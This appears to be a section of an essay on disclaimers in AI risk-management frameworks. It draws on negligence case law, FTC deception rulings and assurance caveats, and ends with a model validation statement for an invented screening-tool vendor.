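In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client went out of business, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, held that someone who gives careless advice can owe compensation to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. But the agency lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

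A disclaimer does not always work this well. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor inspected a modest house for a mortgage lender and reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had missed that the rest of a partly removed chimney lacked proper support, and it later collapsed. The buyer had paid for the report and received a copy, which included a disclaimer. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer was unreasonable and the surveyor had to pay damages. Surveyors knew that buyers like her relied on these reports, and few such buyers could afford a second survey.

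For AI, the legal risk to an author depends on who the reader is. Someone who publishes a free framework usually owes little to a stranger who uses it, even without a disclaimer, because English courts look for a closer relationship. But a consultant paid to assess a named employer's screening tool knows who will rely on the report and for what decision, so a general disclaimer may not be enough.

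### New versions and different users

The argument, made by some authors, that a framework changes too quickly to certify is not convincing for every framework. NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023 and planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST now says a revision is in progress. Version 1.0 therefore went at least two and a half years without a replacement, which is most of the life of a three-year certificate.

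Other frameworks change more often, but a certificate can specify the version it covers, and the FDA agrees in advance to some changes in medical devices. Frequent revision is therefore a poor reason never to seek a review, though it does justify dating a validation statement and explaining what would end its validity.

A more convincing argument is that users must judge their own case. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests treatments for common risks but warns that the advice is general, that some of it will not suit every situation, and that suitable options may be missing. NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions in its companion playbook as apply to them, so two companies that both "use the NIST playbook" could have no practice in common. NIST also accepts that a risk-management framework may not be ready to use where organisations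 cannot yet settle how much AI risk to tolerate.

Even an excellent framework cannot establish whether a screening tool suits a particular employer's applicants. A developer can make this warning more helpful by adding what it has already done. ConveYour's *Pre-Release Testing*, for example, warns that testing is not a guarantee, then explains that the software company examines features for employment-related work more rigorously than it does simple drafting tools. A customer then knows to ask for the results of that examination.

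### Four situations behind one sentence

"No third party has certified this framework" is equally true of four developers in very different situations:

- **Not sought.** The developer could have applied but did not. A reader should ask why, since the reason may be cost, lack of demand or fear of the result.
- **Not available.** Nobody offers the confirmation. A reader can ask whether the developer commissioned an independent audit instead.
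- **Pending.** The developer has applied and is waiting. A reader needs the date of the application and the scope, because some applications never lead to a decision.
- **Refused.** An assessor examined the framework, or at least the application, and said no. A reader needs the reason, and should ask what the developer has changed since.

The sentence could also be true of a developer whose certificate has expired, if readers take "has certified" to mean the present position.

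Suppose that 100 developers publish the bare disclaimer. Eighty never applied, 15 are waiting for a decision and five were refused. A reader who knows only this should put the chance that a given developer was refused at 5%. Now suppose that 70 of those who never applied and 14 of those waiting say so. Sixteen developers still use the bare disclaimer, and five of them were refused, so the chance rises to about 31%. As more developers explain their status, the others have more reason to do the same, because readers will begin to suspect that those who don't were refused.

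A developer that considers a refusal unfair can add a sentence giving the reason for it, and readers can then judge whether that reason matters. For example, an insurer may turn down an accurate tool because the tool lacks past results.

### What a disclaimer cannot do

A disclaimer cannot cancel duties that the law imposes on its writer or readers. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer may not use a contract to limit its liability to a person injured by a defective product. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. In California, a large frontier developer that labels its safety framework "for information only" would still have to follow it, because SB 53 requires it to.

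Firms that use a framework also keep their own legal duties. The ABI states in its disclaimer that nothing in its guide is meant to replace firms' legal obligations. The Jersey Financial Services Commission tells firms in its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* that they remain accountable for outcomes when they use AI. A Jersey bank that harms a customer through its use of AI cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed a vendor's framework.

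A disclaimer that most people will miss also can't correct a misleading advertisement. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable readers may look only at the headline. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, it added that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one.

In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), for example, a US appeals court held that a mailing was deceptive because of the overall impression it gave, even though its small print was truthful. The defendants had posted cheques for about $3.50 to millions of individuals and small businesses. Under the small print, anyone who cashed the cheque agreed to pay for a monthly internet service. About 225,000 recipients were billed, but fewer than 1% of them ever used the service.

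By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises "independently validated, bias-free hiring" on its home page gets little protection from disclaiming third-party certification on page 40 of its framework. The disclaimer would also be evidence that the vendor knew the home page claim was wrong.

AI Verify's publicity is less extreme, but it makes some bold claims alongside its warnings. The headline on the framework's web page is "Show Your AI Is Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards". A company with results like those in the sample report could not show that its AI was safe, only which checks it had and had not done, which is what the tests are designed to show. This does not make the page unlawful, but a vendor that copied the headline to advertise a poor tool could mislead its customers, even if it repeated Singapore's disclaimer underneath.

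### Who ends up with the risk

Critics also object that disclaimers pass the risk to users. The British toolkit lists transferring a risk as one way to treat it, and recommends passing it to whoever is best placed to manage it. For some risks, that is the user. For example, only the employer knows who applies for its jobs and how it uses the tool's rankings.

A framework's author is usually best placed to manage the risk of flaws in the framework itself. If 200 employers each spend $3,000 checking the same scoring rules, they spend $600,000 in total to learn what the author could have learned from one $30,000 audit. Most employers will probably not check at all, and each may assume that someone else has. A rejected applicant is even worse off, because she has probably never seen the framework or its disclaimer and can do nothing to manage the risk.

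A developer can also keep using a disclaimer as an excuse for not seeking outside review. In their review of frontier safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave one company 0% for outside validation of its risk models. The company had written that, "where appropriate", it "may engage relevant and appropriate external actors". A reader cannot tell from this whether the company had asked anyone, or ever would. "Nobody outside the company has reviewed our risk models" would have been more useful, because it is a specific claim that could be proved false. It would also have been more embarrassing, which might encourage the company to commission a review.

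These objections are mostly arguments for better disclaimers, since without a disclaimer, users would bear the same risk and know less about it. But a disclaimer that lets its author avoid liability for careless work, as the surveyor tried to do, can leave users worse off than no disclaimer would. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce disclaimers for this reason.

### Validators disclaim too

Providers of outside assurance also limit what readers may conclude from it. GCAIS, a private standards body that accredits others, states in its *Legal Disclaimer and Terms of Use* that it has no link to any government and that its accreditation does not certify legal compliance. California's SB 813 likewise requires a notice that the state does not endorse any AI system.

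Singapore's AI Verify Foundation runs a "sandbox" in which companies that use generative AI can work with outside testers. Regulators may take part, at least as observers, but the Foundation does not expect them to give participants regulatory certainty. A company should therefore not claim that a test was approved just because an official was present.

The Foundation also accredits firms that test AI, for 12 months at a time. Under the programme's limitation paragraph, the assessment covers only the agreed technical testing "at the time of evaluation", so a reader needs to know the agreed scope and the date. It excludes process and audit governance, later changes and ongoing monitoring. It also excludes risks from differences in how organisations deploy a system, changes in the system's behaviour, and connections to other companies' systems. An employer that sets its own cut-off scores and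 connects a screening tool to its own applicant database would have to examine the risks of both choices itself.

Auditors of security controls write something similar. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor usually includes a paragraph on "inherent limitations", explaining that even well-designed controls may fail because people can make mistakes or get around them. The auditor also warns against projecting the conclusions into the future, because conditions may change or staff may stop following the procedures. Another paragraph restricts the report to readers, such as the company's customers, who know enough to understand it.

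These caveats are true, but auditors put nearly the same words in every report, so readers learn nothing from them about a particular company. A limitation specific to the audit, such as the auditor being refused access to logs, is far more informative.

### A model statement of validation status

In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that an assurance conclusion identify the system and its conditions of use, the evidence, the findings and limitations, the remaining risks and any conditions of approval, who is accountable for the decision, and what would require a new assessment. A developer with little or no outside assurance to report can cover the same points.

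The example below is for Larkfield, an invented company that sells a screening tool. The left column is the complete statement. The "age ratio" is the selection rate for qualified applicants older than forty, divided by the rate for younger qualified applicants.

| Statement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "This statement covers version 2.3 of the Larkfield Risk Method, as of 4 January 2027." | Readers of another version know that they need a different statement. |
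| "We use the method to assess version 6 of our screening tool for office jobs in Germany." | An employer that recruits nurses can see that its use is outside the scope. |
| "In November 2026, Ostrow Statistics compared our estimates of the age ratio with actual results at four employers." | This gives the examiner, the date, the object and the evidence. |
| "At three employers, our estimate was within 0.05 of the actual ratio. At the fourth, we estimated 0.95 and the actual ratio was 0.84." | The bad result shows how wrong the method can be. |
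| "We paid Ostrow a fixed fee and had no right to block its report, which is on our website." | Readers can judge Ostrow's independence and check the summary. |
| "Ostrow did not examine our estimates of other risks, our limit for acceptable risk or the tool's source code." | Readers cannot extend the result to the whole method. |
| "No regulator has approved the method, and we know of none that approves such methods." | The status is "not available". "We know of none" allows for a scheme that Larkfield missed. |
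| "We have not sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which would cover our management system." | The status is "not sought", and a later certificate will be harder to misread. |
| "In June 2026 an insurer refused to cover the tool because we had too few past results. Our application to a second insurer is pending." | This gives both a refusal and its reason. The applications concern the tool, so cover would not mean that an insurer had accepted the method. |
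| "Our head of risk has accepted the remaining risk of selling the tool. Employers must test it on their own applicants before they use it." | Someone at Larkfield is accountable, and users know which check is left to them. |
| "This statement does not reduce our legal duties or those of our customers." | It prevents a common misunderstanding and adds no legal protection. |
| "It expires on 31 December 2027, or earlier if we change the method, retrain the tool or find an age ratio below 0.80 at any employer." | A reader can check whether the statement is still current. |

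Larkfield could shorten this on its product page to "Outside check of age-ratio estimates at four employers, November 2026; no regulatory approval or certification", with a link to the full text. The shorter "Independently validated" would be misleading, because Ostrow checked only one kind of estimate, and it was far off at one of the four employers.
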